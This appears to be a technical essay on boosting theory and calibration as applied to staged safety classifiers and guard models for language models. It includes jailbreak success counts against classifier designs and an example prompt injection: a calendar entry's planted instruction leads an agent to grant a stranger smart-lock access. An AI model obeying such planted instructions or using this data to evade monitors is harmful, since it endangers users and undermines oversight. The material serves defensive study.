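This rule needs a real probability, and AdaBoost's score doesn't reliably provide one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the usual conversion multiplies the judges' odds, as if each judge supplied independent evidence. In the ten-output example, the odds for A, B and C were 7 to 3, 11 to 3 and 19 to 3. Their product is about 54 to 1, which gives the earlier figure of 98%. With many judges, the product can become implausibly large. If 346 judges each have a weighted error of 0.4, and 208 of them outvote the other 138, the odds are more than a trillion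 to one.

The remedy is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that about 10% of the outputs given a probability of 10% really are unsafe. Platt scaling fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B)),

where s is the share of the vote weight for "unsafe". The developer chooses A and B using labelled outputs that played no part in training. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any step function that never decreases.

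Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, tested these methods on eight problems. They measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is lower for better predictions. For boosted decision trees, it fell from 0.484 with the raw vote shares to 0.380 with Platt scaling and 0.381 with isotonic regression. The usual conversion from f(x) raised it to 0.560. With fewer than about 2,000 calibration examples, Platt scaling did better because isotonic regression overfitted.

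The calibration set also has to reflect the real base rate. If half of its outputs are unsafe, a calibrated score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that an output is unsafe. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, these odds must be divided by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%. Neither this correction nor Platt scaling changes the order of the outputs, so neither can fix a detector that ranks unsafe outputs below safe ones.

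Researchers have also built costs into training. Nikolaou and colleagues found 15 cost-sensitive versions of AdaBoost, but their theoretical analysis supported only three. Once calibrated, these three performed equally well across 18 datasets. Nikolaou and colleagues recommend the simplest, the original AdaBoost with calibrated probabilities and a shifted threshold. Their tests used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and cost ratios of at most 100 to 1, so the results are only a rough guide to much rarer harms.

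Others prefer to use the costs from the start. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part II* (2015) favours a version that sets the initial weights by cost. *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class* (Appel, Burgos-Artizzu and Perona, 2016) argues that ordinary training can waste weak learners on distinctions that matter little, and that estimated probabilities are often inaccurate.

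### How many unsafe outputs a test needs

A detector can miss nothing in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If its miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent unsafe outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n, so zero misses gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the miss rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

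Showing that a miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 unsafe outputs with no misses. With one miss it takes about 474, and with two, about 630. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to label about 3 million randomly chosen outputs to find 300 unsafe ones.

Labelling only the flagged outputs measures the detector's precision but not how many unsafe outputs it misses. Checking a small sample of the passed outputs helps little. If the developer checks 1,000 of them and finds none unsafe, up to 0.3% of passed outputs could still be unsafe. That is 30 times the base rate, so the detector could be missing every unsafe output.

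Most developers instead collect unsafe outputs deliberately, often by paying people to attack the model. The measured miss rate applies only to outputs like those they collected. They have to measure the false positive rate on a separate sample of ordinary traffic. To show that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 safe outputs with no false alarms.

Many published tests are much smaller. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a staged guardrail that missed 6 of 397 violations and flagged 1 of 238 safe cases. The 95% upper bounds are about 3.0% for the miss rate and 2.0% for the false positive rate. If 1 in 10,000 outputs were unsafe, 2.3% of alarms would be correct at the measured false positive rate of 0.42%, but only 0.5% would be correct at the upper bound of 2.0%.

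When a test set contains too many attacks, reducing their weight is better than discarding some of them. Researchers testing detectors of hijacked agents originally discarded attacks to match a 2% attack rate. For one detector, discarding made the uncertainty interval about 2.5 times as wide as weighting did.

### Weak learning with unequal costs

If a miss counts for much more than a false alarm, a judge that flags nearly everything can have a low weighted error even if it can't recognise unsafe outputs. In *Of Dice and Games*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024) worked out how low the weighted error must be for boosting to work.

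Let e₊ be the share of the total weight on safe outputs that a judge wrongly flags, and e₋ the share on unsafe outputs that it wrongly passes. If a false positive costs w₊ and a false negative costs w₋, the judge's cost is w₊e₊ + w₋e₋. Suppose a learner can always produce a judge with a cost of at most z, up to a small slack, on every distribution of examples. Bressan and colleagues proved that this guarantee is boostable exactly when

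z < w₊w₋ / (w₊ + w₋).

A biased coin can meet any bound on expected cost at or above this threshold. It flags each output with probability w₋/(w₊ + w₋), regardless of its content. The expected cost is then w₊w₋/(w₊ + w₋) for safe and unsafe outputs alike, so it doesn't depend on the mix of outputs. When both costs are 1, the threshold is 1/2, as in ordinary boosting.

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100, so the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is unsafe, a detector that never flags anything has an average cost of 0.01 on ordinary traffic. But its cost rises to 100 if all the weight moves to unsafe outputs, so it fails the guarantee, which must hold on every distribution.

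The boosting algorithm increases the weight of each mistake according to its cost. It then flags an output only if the share of judges voting "unsafe" is above w₋/(w₊ + w₋), which is also the rate at which the coin flags outputs. In this example, more than 99% of the judges must vote to flag. The threshold is this high, even though misses are so costly, because judges trained with these costs can flag safe outputs very often, so even a few votes for "safe" are strong evidence that an output is safe.

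The proof relies on the reweighting, which brings the judges' average cost on each training output below the threshold. This means that fewer than 1 in 101 judges passed the output if it is unsafe, and fewer than 100 in 101 flagged it if it is safe. The cut-off therefore classifies every training output correctly.

Very unequal costs can greatly increase the bound on the number of training rounds. If the larger cost is scaled to 1, the bound is of order ln(n)/(V − z)², where n is the number of training outputs and V is the threshold. In this example V is 0.0099, so the bound is at least about 10,000·ln(n), ignoring constants, compared with about 100·ln(n) for equal costs and an edge of 0.1.

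A developer may prefer to limit each kind of error separately. Bressan and colleagues proved that a joint guarantee of e₊ and e₋ is boostable exactly when

√e₊ + √e₋ < 1.

For the pair (0.1, 0.4), the square roots sum to 0.949, so the guarantee is boostable. For (0.2, 0.35), they sum to 1.039, so that guarantee is not boostable.

In this version, the coin's probability of flagging can depend on the mix of outputs. Suppose two-thirds of the weight is on unsafe outputs. The coin must flag with probability at most 0.3 to keep e₊ at or below 0.1, and at least 0.4 to keep e₋ at or below 0.4. No coin can do both, so a learner that meets the guarantee (0.1, 0.4) must have some skill. For (0.2, 0.35), the hardest mix for the coin has about 57% of the weight on unsafe outputs, and even then flagging with probability 0.42 satisfies both limits.

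Although the paper sometimes calls e₊ and e₋ rates, they are shares of all examples. This difference can change whether a judge is boostable. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.35 on every reweighting is wrong on at most 35% of the total weight, so it always has an edge of at least 0.15 and is boostable. A guarantee with the same two numbers as shares is not boostable. The clean division between boostable guarantees and coin tosses holds only for two labels.

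### The Viola–Jones face detector

The classic success of boosting on a rare target is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). It scans about 50,000 windows per photograph, each with a different combination of position and size, and at most a few dozen contain faces. Each weak classifier compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and AdaBoost chooses from more than 180,000 such comparisons. The classifiers it chose early had error rates of 0.1 to 0.3, while later ones had error rates of 0.4 to 0.5.

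A single vote of 200 features found 95% of faces, with one false alarm per 14,084 windows, or three or four in a typical photograph. It took 0.7 seconds to process each photograph. Viola and Jones then built a cascade of 38 boosted votes, in which a window must pass every stage to count as a face. They lowered the threshold of each stage so that it would miss very few faces. One vote of two features kept every face in a validation set while rejecting 60% of the other windows.

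If each of a cascade's 20 stages keeps 99.5% of the faces and half of the other windows that reach it, the cascade keeps 90% of the faces and about one in a million of the other windows. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on non-faces that all the earlier stages had wrongly passed. They could draw these mistakes from about 350 million windows in 9,544 images without faces.

On 130 test images with 507 faces and about 75 million windows, the cascade found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false alarms, so about 90% of its detections were correct even though there was only one face per 148,000 windows. That ratio is only a rough base rate because the system merged overlapping detections. The cascade had 6,061 features but evaluated only about 10 per window, so it could process 15 images a second. A majority vote of three similar detectors raised the detection rate only to 92.1% at the same number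 of false alarms, which Viola and Jones attributed to correlated errors.

The follow-up paper *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* describes an attempt to make AdaBoost favour faces during training. Starting with more weight on faces had little effect, because AdaBoost's reweighting cancelled it after one round. The new method therefore spreads the extra weight across all the rounds. At a detection rate of 91%, this halved false alarms, though the cascades trained with and without the change had seen different non-faces. Nikolaou and colleagues later found no such advantage over shifting the threshold once they had calibrated the scores.

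Face detection was also easier in two ways. Every window in an image without faces is a correctly labelled negative example, so the researchers had an enormous supply of negatives. The people in the photographs also weren't trying to evade the detector.

### Staged safety classifiers

Kramár and colleagues trace today's staged monitors for language models back to the Viola–Jones detector. In these monitors, a judge that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a judge that needs more.

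*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first published safeguard of this kind, which used separate classifiers for users' inputs and the model's outputs but did not use stages. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

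Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the successor. For each design, the table gives the compute used relative to their version of the 2025 design and the number of attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
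| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Most of the probe's saving follows from simple arithmetic. In the design with two classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and sends it about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so its total is about 0.055, roughly an eightfold reduction, in line with the table.

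The probe also gives the second judge a less imbalanced mix of safe and unsafe exchanges. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is unsafe and the probe catches 99% of these, about 1 in 560 of the exchanges it sends on will be unsafe. But the safe exchanges it sends on are the harder cases. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so the second judge has to correct many of these false alarms. The second judge can't catch an unsafe exchange that the probe failed to flag. Unlike Viola and Jones, the researchers did not train the second judge specifically on the first judge's mistakes.

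The refusal rate in the table is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct refusals. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were unsafe and the final system refused all of these, one in five of its refusals would be correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes the same distinction for its block rates, which can't be used to calculate error rates without labelled examples. The size of the drop in refusals from the 2025 system depends on the baseline, which is 0.38% in the original paper but 0.073% in the newer paper's own version of that system.

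The paper doesn't give a miss rate for the complete system. The closest figure is for the probe alone, which let through about 1.4% of recorded attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The count of serious attacks instead measures how often determined people found a way through. If the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.024 per thousand. The oldest design's measured rate of 0.019 per thousand is below that bound, so the count alone does not establish that the newest design is harder to attack.

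## What edge is enough when there are K labels

A judge with two labels beats chance exactly when it is right more than half the time. With more labels, a judge can beat chance and still be wrong more than half the time. For example, a judge that chooses among "safe" and 13 hazard categories beats chance at 7.2% accuracy, but it would need about seven times that accuracy to reach 50%.

Researchers have based boosting algorithms on both requirements, and on a third that compares the right label with each wrong label separately. Mukherjee and Schapire worked out which of them boosting requires. They call a pool boostable if some weighted plurality vote is right on every labelled output.

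| Algorithm | What some judge must achieve, whatever the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost.M1 | Accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ | Stronger than necessary |
| SAMME | Accuracy of at least 1/K + γ | Too weak |
| AdaBoost.MR | Give the right label more often than a specified wrong one, for any weights on pairs of an output and a wrong label | Exactly right |

A requirement is stronger than necessary if some boostable pools fail it, and too weak if some pools that meet it aren't boostable.

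### Accuracy above 1/2

AdaBoost.M1 is Freund and Schapire's most direct extension of AdaBoost. It computes errors, votes and weights as before, and the label with the most vote weight wins. If the pool always contains a judge with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ, the minimax theorem again implies that some weighted vote gives the right label at least 1/2 + γ of the vote weight on every output, so no wrong label can win.

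But a label can win a plurality with far less than half of the votes. Suppose there are five outputs, five judges and at least four labels. Judge 1 is right on outputs 1 and 2, judge 2 on outputs 2 and 3, and so on, up to judge 5, which is right on outputs 5 and 1. On each output, two judges give the right label and the other three give three different wrong ones. An equal vote is right on all five outputs, by two votes to one, but each judge is only 40% accurate, so AdaBoost.M1 fails in the first round. AdaBoost can't reverse a bad judge's verdict, as it could with two labels, because ruling out one of four labels still leaves three.

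Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-class AdaBoost*, demonstrated this failure on simulated data. They generated 3,000 training examples of ten random numbers each, sorted them into three equal classes by distance from the origin, and ran AdaBoost with small decision trees. The trees' weighted error started below 1/2, rose above it after a few rounds and then settled at exactly 1/2. From then on AdaBoost was stuck, as in the altered ten-output example. The test error levelled off at about 53%, compared with 67% for random guessing, so the trees had useful information that AdaBoost could no longer combine.

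Another algorithm, AdaBoost.MH, turns the problem into yes-or-no questions, one for each label. Mukherjee and Schapire proved that its requirement is identical to AdaBoost.M1's when each judge names a single label, although the two look quite different. They are not equivalent for judges that answer each question separately, which is the kind AdaBoost.MH was designed for.

### Accuracy above 1/K

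Zhu and colleagues proposed SAMME as a remedy. It changes only the formula for a judge's vote:

α = ln((1−ε)/ε) + ln(K−1).

This vote is positive whenever the judge's accuracy is above 1/K. With 14 labels, a judge that is right on 12% of the weight gets a vote of −1.99 + 2.56, or about 0.57. When K is 2, the extra term is zero and SAMME gives the same verdicts as AdaBoost.

After each round, SAMME multiplies the weights of the judge's mistakes by e^α and rescales all the weights to sum to one. The mistakes then make up exactly (K−1)/K of the total weight, so the judge's accuracy falls to 1/K. AdaBoost does the same with two labels, where chance is 1/2.

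SAMME did much better on the simulated data. Its test error fell quickly and was still falling after 600 rounds. Zhu and colleagues concluded that each classifier only needs to beat random guessing. That gives every vote a positive weight, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined verdict is right.

Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Boosting*, give a simple counterexample. Three outputs, a, b and c, have the right labels 1, 2 and 3. There are two judges:

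- Judge 1 gives a and b the label 1, and c the label 3.
- Judge 2 gives a and b the label 2, and c the label 3.

Both judges are right on c, and neither ever tells a from b. Judge 1 is wrong only on b, and judge 2 only on a. The table follows SAMME for four rounds, with the judge that has the lower weighted error in each round. (They tie in the first, which here goes to judge 1.)

| Round | Weights of a, b and c | Judge | Weighted error | Vote | Combined label for a and b |
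|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 2 | 1/6 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 1 | 4/15 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 10/33, 2/3, 1/33 | 2 | 10/33 | 1.53 | 2 |

The judges continue to alternate, and their weighted errors approach 1/3. Chance error is 2/3, so every judge does well better than chance in every round. But the combined verdict always gives a and b the same label, so it is wrong on at least one output in three, and adding rounds only changes which output that is.

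The exponential loss that SAMME minimises explains why it doesn't detect the problem. On each output, the loss is

exp(−A(r − 1/K)),

where A is the sum of all the votes so far and r is the right label's share of them. The loss therefore becomes small once r stays above 1/K. With two labels, a share above 1/2 means that the right label has won. With three, a label can have more than a third of the vote and still lose. In the example, the right label's share on a and b approaches 1/2, so the loss there shrinks by about 37% every two rounds and tends to zero. The error stays at one in three.

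The judges beat chance because they rule out label 3 for a and b, and a blind choice between labels 1 and 2 is then right half the time. Mukherjee and Schapire give a more extreme example, with two outputs and three available labels. One judge always answers 1 and the other always answers 2. Neither uses the output, yet however the outputs are weighted, one of the judges is right on at least half of the weight.

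SAMME can still work well in practice, as it did with the decision trees, if the classifiers can distinguish all the labels. But accuracy above 1/K doesn't show that they can.

### Cost matrices

To rule out such pools, boosting needs to test whether a judge can tell particular labels apart. Mukherjee and Schapire do this with a cost matrix, a table that sets the penalty for giving each label to each output. In every round, the booster chooses a matrix and requires a judge with a low total penalty. The matrix below extends one of theirs to the outputs a, b and c.

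| Output | Right label | Cost of answering 1 | Cost of answering 2 | Cost of answering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judge 1 answers 1 on both a and b, so its total cost is −1 + 1, or 0. Judge 2's total is 1 − 1, also 0. A guesser that picks each label a third of the time also has an expected cost of 0. The matrix gives no credit for avoiding label 3 on a and b, so neither judge does better than the guesser.

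The requirements in the first table of this section differ in which matrices they allow. SAMME's matrices must assign the same cost to every wrong label on a given output, so they can make b more important than a but can't single out the confusion between labels 1 and 2. AdaBoost.MR allows any non-negative costs for the wrong labels and sets the right label's cost to minus their sum. Each row then sums to zero, so uniform guessing has an expected cost of zero.

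AdaBoost.MR's requirement also has a simpler form, which uses weights on pairs, each made up of an output and one of its wrong labels. A judge scores 1 on a pair if it gives the right label, −1 if it gives the wrong label in the pair, and 0 if it gives any other label. For every choice of weights that sum to one, some judge must have a weighted average score of at least g, a fixed positive number. With two labels, this is the score from the earlier minimax game, so g is 2γ.

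Mukherjee and Schapire proved that a pool of judges is boostable exactly when it meets this requirement. The proof is the same as with two labels, except that the weights are on pairs instead of outputs. The five judges in the earlier example are only 40% accurate, but they meet the requirement with g = 1/5, which is the margin of their equal vote. The pool that can't distinguish a from b does not meet the requirement.

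Mukherjee and Schapire also studied a family of intermediate requirements. Each compares the judges with a particular random guesser that is slightly more likely to give the right label than any wrong one. The guessers differ in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Beating any one of them on every matrix that gives the right label the smallest penalty is enough for boosting, but for each guesser, some boostable pool fails to beat it. The best choice of guesser depends on how a good final vote would divide its weight among the labels, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

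AdaBoost.MR's requirement avoids this choice, but it can be hard to use. In *Online Multiclass Boosting*, Jung, Goetz and Tewari (2018) say the necessary and sufficient condition is computationally intractable in practice, so they compare their learners with a single guesser. Mukherjee and Schapire found that computing the optimal strategy usually takes exponential time, but they also derived an efficient, suboptimal algorithm that drives the training error to zero exponentially fast whenever the pool is boostable.

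### An edge over 1/K rules out one label

Although an edge over 1/K can't guarantee the right label, it can always identify one wrong label for each training output. Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues prove this with a simple boosting procedure:

1. Give each of the n outputs a weight of 1.
2. Obtain a judge whose accuracy is at least 1/K + γ under the current weights, after scaling them to sum to one.
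3. Multiply the weight of every output that the judge gets right by e^−η, where η is a small positive number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and then give each judge one vote.

The claim is that the label with the fewest votes on an output is certainly wrong.

To see why, let aₜ be the accuracy of the judge in round t. For η above zero, e^−η is at most 1 − η + η²/2. The total weight therefore shrinks in that round by a factor of at most

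1 − ηaₜ + η²/2 ≤ exp(−ηaₜ + η²/2).

The total starts at n and every aₜ is at least 1/K + γ, so after T rounds the total is at most

n·exp(−ηT(1/K + γ) + η²T/2).

Now take any output, and let v be the number of judges that gave it the right label. Its weight is e^−ηv, which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

v/T ≥ 1/K + γ − ln(n)/(ηT) − η/2.

With η = γ/2 and T at least 8·ln(n)/γ², each of the last two terms is at most γ/4. Therefore

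v/T ≥ 1/K + γ/2.

So the right label gets more than 1/K of the votes on every training output. The K labels average at most 1/K of the votes each, so the label with the fewest votes gets at most 1/K and must be a wrong label.

For 1,000 outputs and an edge of 0.1, this takes 5,527 rounds. In the three-output example, the judges split their votes on outputs a and b between labels 1 and 2, and label 3 gets none. The vote correctly excludes label 3 but doesn't settle which of the other two is right. On output c, neither label 1 nor label 2 gets any votes, and either can be safely excluded.

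With enough labelled outputs, the same elimination also works on most new ones. Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues show this with a compression argument. Rerunning the weak learner on the examples it received would rebuild the whole vote. If those examples are a small part of the labelled set, the vote has in effect passed a test on all the others.

### The ladder of thresholds

Higher accuracy rules out more labels. If a learner guarantees an accuracy above 1/3 on every reweighting, then after boosting, the right label gets more than a third of the votes on every training output. At most two labels can get that many, so the right label is one of at most two candidates. Choosing between them at random is right at least half the time.

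In general, the important thresholds for the guaranteed error are

1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, (K−1)/K.

Bressan and colleagues explain that a learner whose guaranteed error is just below one of these thresholds can be boosted to the next lower one, but in general no further. If the guaranteed error is below 1/2, boosting can make it as small as one likes. The table applies this to 14 labels.

| Guaranteed accuracy before boosting | Labels left on the shortlist, at most | Guaranteed accuracy after boosting |
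|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 13 | 7.7% |
| 12% | 8 | 12.5% |
| 21% | 4 | 25% |
| 40% | 2 | 50% |
| 51% | 1 | As close to 100% as one likes |

Accuracy just above chance (7.1%) therefore yields only 7.7%. The second row corresponds to an edge of about 0.05. With two labels, boosting could turn the same edge into almost perfect accuracy, but here it adds only half a percentage point.

Even that small gain can take a lot of computation. The number of rounds depends on how far the accuracy is above the highest threshold it exceeds. For an accuracy of 12%, that threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%, and with 1,000 outputs the bound above gives about 700,000 rounds.

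Boosting can't always go further. Suppose we have a reliable shortlist of two labels for each output, but which of them is right follows no pattern. A learner that picks one of the two at random has an expected accuracy of 50% under any weights, and no combination of such guesses can do better on new outputs. Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues proved that for any class of problems with a reliable shortlist of fixed length, the best guaranteed accuracy is one divided by the length of the shortest such list.

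The ladder shows what an accuracy guarantee implies when nothing else is known about the learner, so a particular pool can do better. The five judges in the earlier example guarantee only 40% accuracy, which the ladder raises to 50%, but their plurality vote is right on every output because their wrong answers are spread over different labels. A guarantee about accuracy alone doesn't include how the errors are spread.

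Bressan and colleagues extended the ladder to mistakes with unequal costs. For each set of labels, they calculate the lowest expected cost that a random guesser can guarantee if it knows only that the right label is in the set. These values replace 1/2, 2/3 and so on, and there can be up to 2^K of them.

Suppose the labels are "safe", "self-harm" and "weapons". Confusing the two hazards gives a loss of 0.1, and any other mistake gives a loss of 1. If an output is known to be one of the two hazards, guessing between them at random gives an expected loss of 0.05. If it is known only to be either safe or self-harm, the lowest expected loss that guessing can guarantee is 0.5. With all three labels possible, that figure is about 0.51. A learner that guarantees a loss just below 0.5 can therefore be boosted to a loss of 0.05. The boosted shortlists never contain both "safe" and a hazard, so they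 reliably separate safe outputs from unsafe ones, though they may not identify the hazard.

### An edge on every shortlist

The ladder also suggests how to repair the weak-learning condition. After boosting rules out one of 14 labels, chance accuracy among the remaining 13 is 1/13. The learner needs an accuracy above 1/13 to rule out another label, above 1/12 to rule out the next, and so on. An edge over 1/14 does not guarantee any of these.

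Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues therefore give the learner a shortlist for each output along with the weights. Their condition is that for every reweighting, and for all shortlists of k labels that contain the right one, the learner must return a judge with

accuracy ≥ 1/k + γ.

The shortlists can differ from one output to the next, and the condition must hold for every k from 2 to K. When k equals K, it is the same as SAMME's condition. When k is 2, the learner must do better than chance at choosing between the right label and any single wrong one. The judges in the counterexample fail this requirement. With the shortlist "1 or 2" for both a and b, and half the weight on each, both judges are 50% accurate. With 14 labels there are 91 pairs, and the learner must be able to separate all of them.

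A shortlist helps only if the judge can use it. If the judges in a fixed pool ignore the shortlist, their accuracy is the same with or without it, and the k = 2 case requires an accuracy above 1/2 on every reweighting, just as AdaBoost.M1 does. A prompted language model can use a shortlist if the developer prompts it to choose from the list. A classifier that returns a score for every label can choose the highest-scoring label on the list.

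The boosting algorithm has two stages. When K is very large, it first produces a shortlist of possible labels for each output. It trains a judge on all n labelled outputs, then another on those the first got wrong, and so on. Each judge is right on at least a fraction γ of the outputs that remain. After about ln(n)/γ judges, none remain, so for every output at least one judge has named the right label. An output's shortlist is the set of labels the judges gave it. With 1,000 outputs and an edge γ of 0.1, the algorithm needs at most 70 judges, so each shortlist has at most 70 labels even if K is a million.

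The algorithm then runs the elimination procedure on the shortlists, removes at least one wrong label from each, and passes the shorter lists back to the learner. It stops when one label is left. With 14 labels, the algorithm can skip the initial stage and needs at most 13 eliminations. At 5,527 rounds each, 13 eliminations would take about 72,000 calls to the learner.

In general, the number of calls to the learner is of order 1/γ³, ignoring logarithms. Neither this number nor the number of labelled outputs depends on K, but the bound on the number of labelled outputs is very large. For an edge of 0.1 and a final error of 1%, the bound is more than 10 million times the number of examples the learner needs per call. The algorithm also needs an estimate of γ, and it may fail if the estimate is too high. The developer can start with a guess and halve it after each failure, which adds little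 to the running time.

Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues prove their error bound assuming only that the learner has its edge on the weights and shortlists that arise during the run, so a developer doesn't have to establish the condition for every possible shortlist. If the edge disappears partway through, the developer could see from the shortlists at that point which labels the learner can't separate.

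### How the cost depends on K

In some versions of boosting, the number of labels has little effect on the number of judges. Jung and colleagues studied learners that receive outputs one at a time and update after each. Suppose each learner does at least as well as a guesser that is 10 percentage points more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. In the long run, the error of an equal vote among N learners is at most

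(K−1)·exp(−0.1²·N/2).

Reaching an error of 1% requires about 920 learners with two labels, 1,430 with 14 labels and 2,300 with 1,000 labels. But in the worst case, the number of outputs needed to train the learners to a given error grows at least in proportion to K.

In 2021, Brukhim, Hazan and colleagues found a different difficulty in *Multiclass Boosting and the Cost of Weak Learning*. Their weak learner searches a fixed class of simple judges for one whose ordinary weighted error is close to the lowest in the class. They assume that some plurality vote of these judges labels every output correctly with a margin of at least γ. They boost the learner with a variant of AdaBoost that weights pairs of an output and a wrong label, as AdaBoost.MR does.

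This learner only counts errors, so the booster can't directly train it to avoid one particular wrong label. Instead, the booster has to give it a copy of the output for each of the other labels, with that label marked as correct. This spreads the useful signal over about K copies, so the learner must come within about γ/K of the best judge in its class. With standard methods, this takes a number of examples that grows as K². The booster can make these examples from outputs it already has, and the number of labelled outputs it needs grows only with the logarithm of K.

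Brukhim, Hazan and colleagues also proved that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. In their hard case, every output has the same correct label. Each judge is right on one output and gives a single wrong label to all the others. Only a vote that includes every judge in the class works, and one judge's wrong label is chosen at random from nearly all K labels. The booster can find this judge only through the learner. It can test many labels at once, which requires a very accurate learner, or a few at a time, which takes many rounds. Either the number of rounds or the number of examples in some round must be at least of order √K.

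The lower bound is compatible with the shortlist algorithm, even though the resources that algorithm needs do not depend on K. The bound covers only boosters that output a plurality vote and use a learner that minimises ordinary error. The shortlist algorithm instead eliminates labels in stages, and its learner, rather than minimising ordinary error, can use the shortlists to focus on the labels that remain.

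The hard case also fails the shortlist condition. When γ is 0.05, it has ten outputs, and each judge is right on only one. With equal weights on the outputs, every judge is 10% accurate, but a shortlist of two labels would require more than 50%. The shortlist algorithm avoids a resource requirement that grows with K because it assumes a stronger learner.

The lower bound matters little for most safety policies. It assumes that K is greater than 2/γ, so when γ is 0.1 it applies only to 21 labels or more. Even with 1,000 labels and 20 rounds, it requires only that the learner receive at least 25 examples in some round. For a judge with 14 labels, being unable to distinguish two hazard categories is a more serious obstacle than the number of categories.

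## Sorting unsafe outputs into hazard categories

A judge that confuses two hazard categories may still tell both from "safe", which is enough if the developer only wants to block unsafe outputs. The developer also needs to know the category if a reply about self-harm should lead to a helpline and a reply about weapons to a suspended account.

### The categories in use

Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 has 14 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and elections. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of the model's verdict reads "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is unsafe, a second line lists every category it violates. Developers can replace the categories with their own.

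NVIDIA, which hosts the model, says the model's categories are based on a list from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards for the current version of that list. Two of them, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual", so a developer can leave them out where they do no harm.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines eight categories for outputs, and *BELLS-O* (2026) uses 11. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues merged the categories of existing datasets into 15. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which follows Chinese regulations, has 31 in five groups. If each output gets exactly one label and "safe" is one of the possible labels, K ranges from 9 to 32 across these lists.

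*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, only four of which can sort prompts into user-defined categories.

### Outputs that belong to several categories

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an effort to make the benchmark's hazard categories mutually exclusive. In the later version of the benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues assign each test prompt to one hazard but warn that the response may violate a different one, or several. Their annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category.

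Overlaps are hard to avoid because some categories describe the act, others the victim and others the means. In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, an AI agent looks up a doctor's appointment in a user's calendar. The entry contains a planted instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent carries it out. The annotators labelled this as an agent-safety failure, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

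Of the 16,423 unsafe samples in that dataset, 35% belong to two or more categories. Automatic labeling can miss this overlap. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3 to sort prompts into seven broad categories. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in their main training set included two categories. Broader categories overlap less, and the datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Llama Guard 3 usually assigns one category even when several apply.

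The theory of boosting with K labels assumes that each output has exactly one right label. When an output can involve several hazards, asking a yes-or-no question about each hazard is more practical than treating every combination as a separate label, because ten hazards would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labels.

Category labels also take more work to collect. Mo and colleagues had three language models label 32,460 samples and accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 samples, and people had to settle the other 12,327.

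### Detection and naming in published tests

Mo and colleagues measured both abilities on the same data. The table gives the percentage of samples that each guard correctly labelled safe or unsafe, followed by its category F1, also as a percentage. Category F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, calculated only on the unsafe samples, so false alarms on safe samples do not affect it.

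| Guard | Original model: accuracy | Category F1 | After further training: accuracy | Category F1 | Same trained model on new sources: accuracy | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70.0 | 3.9 | 88.2 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 28.9 |
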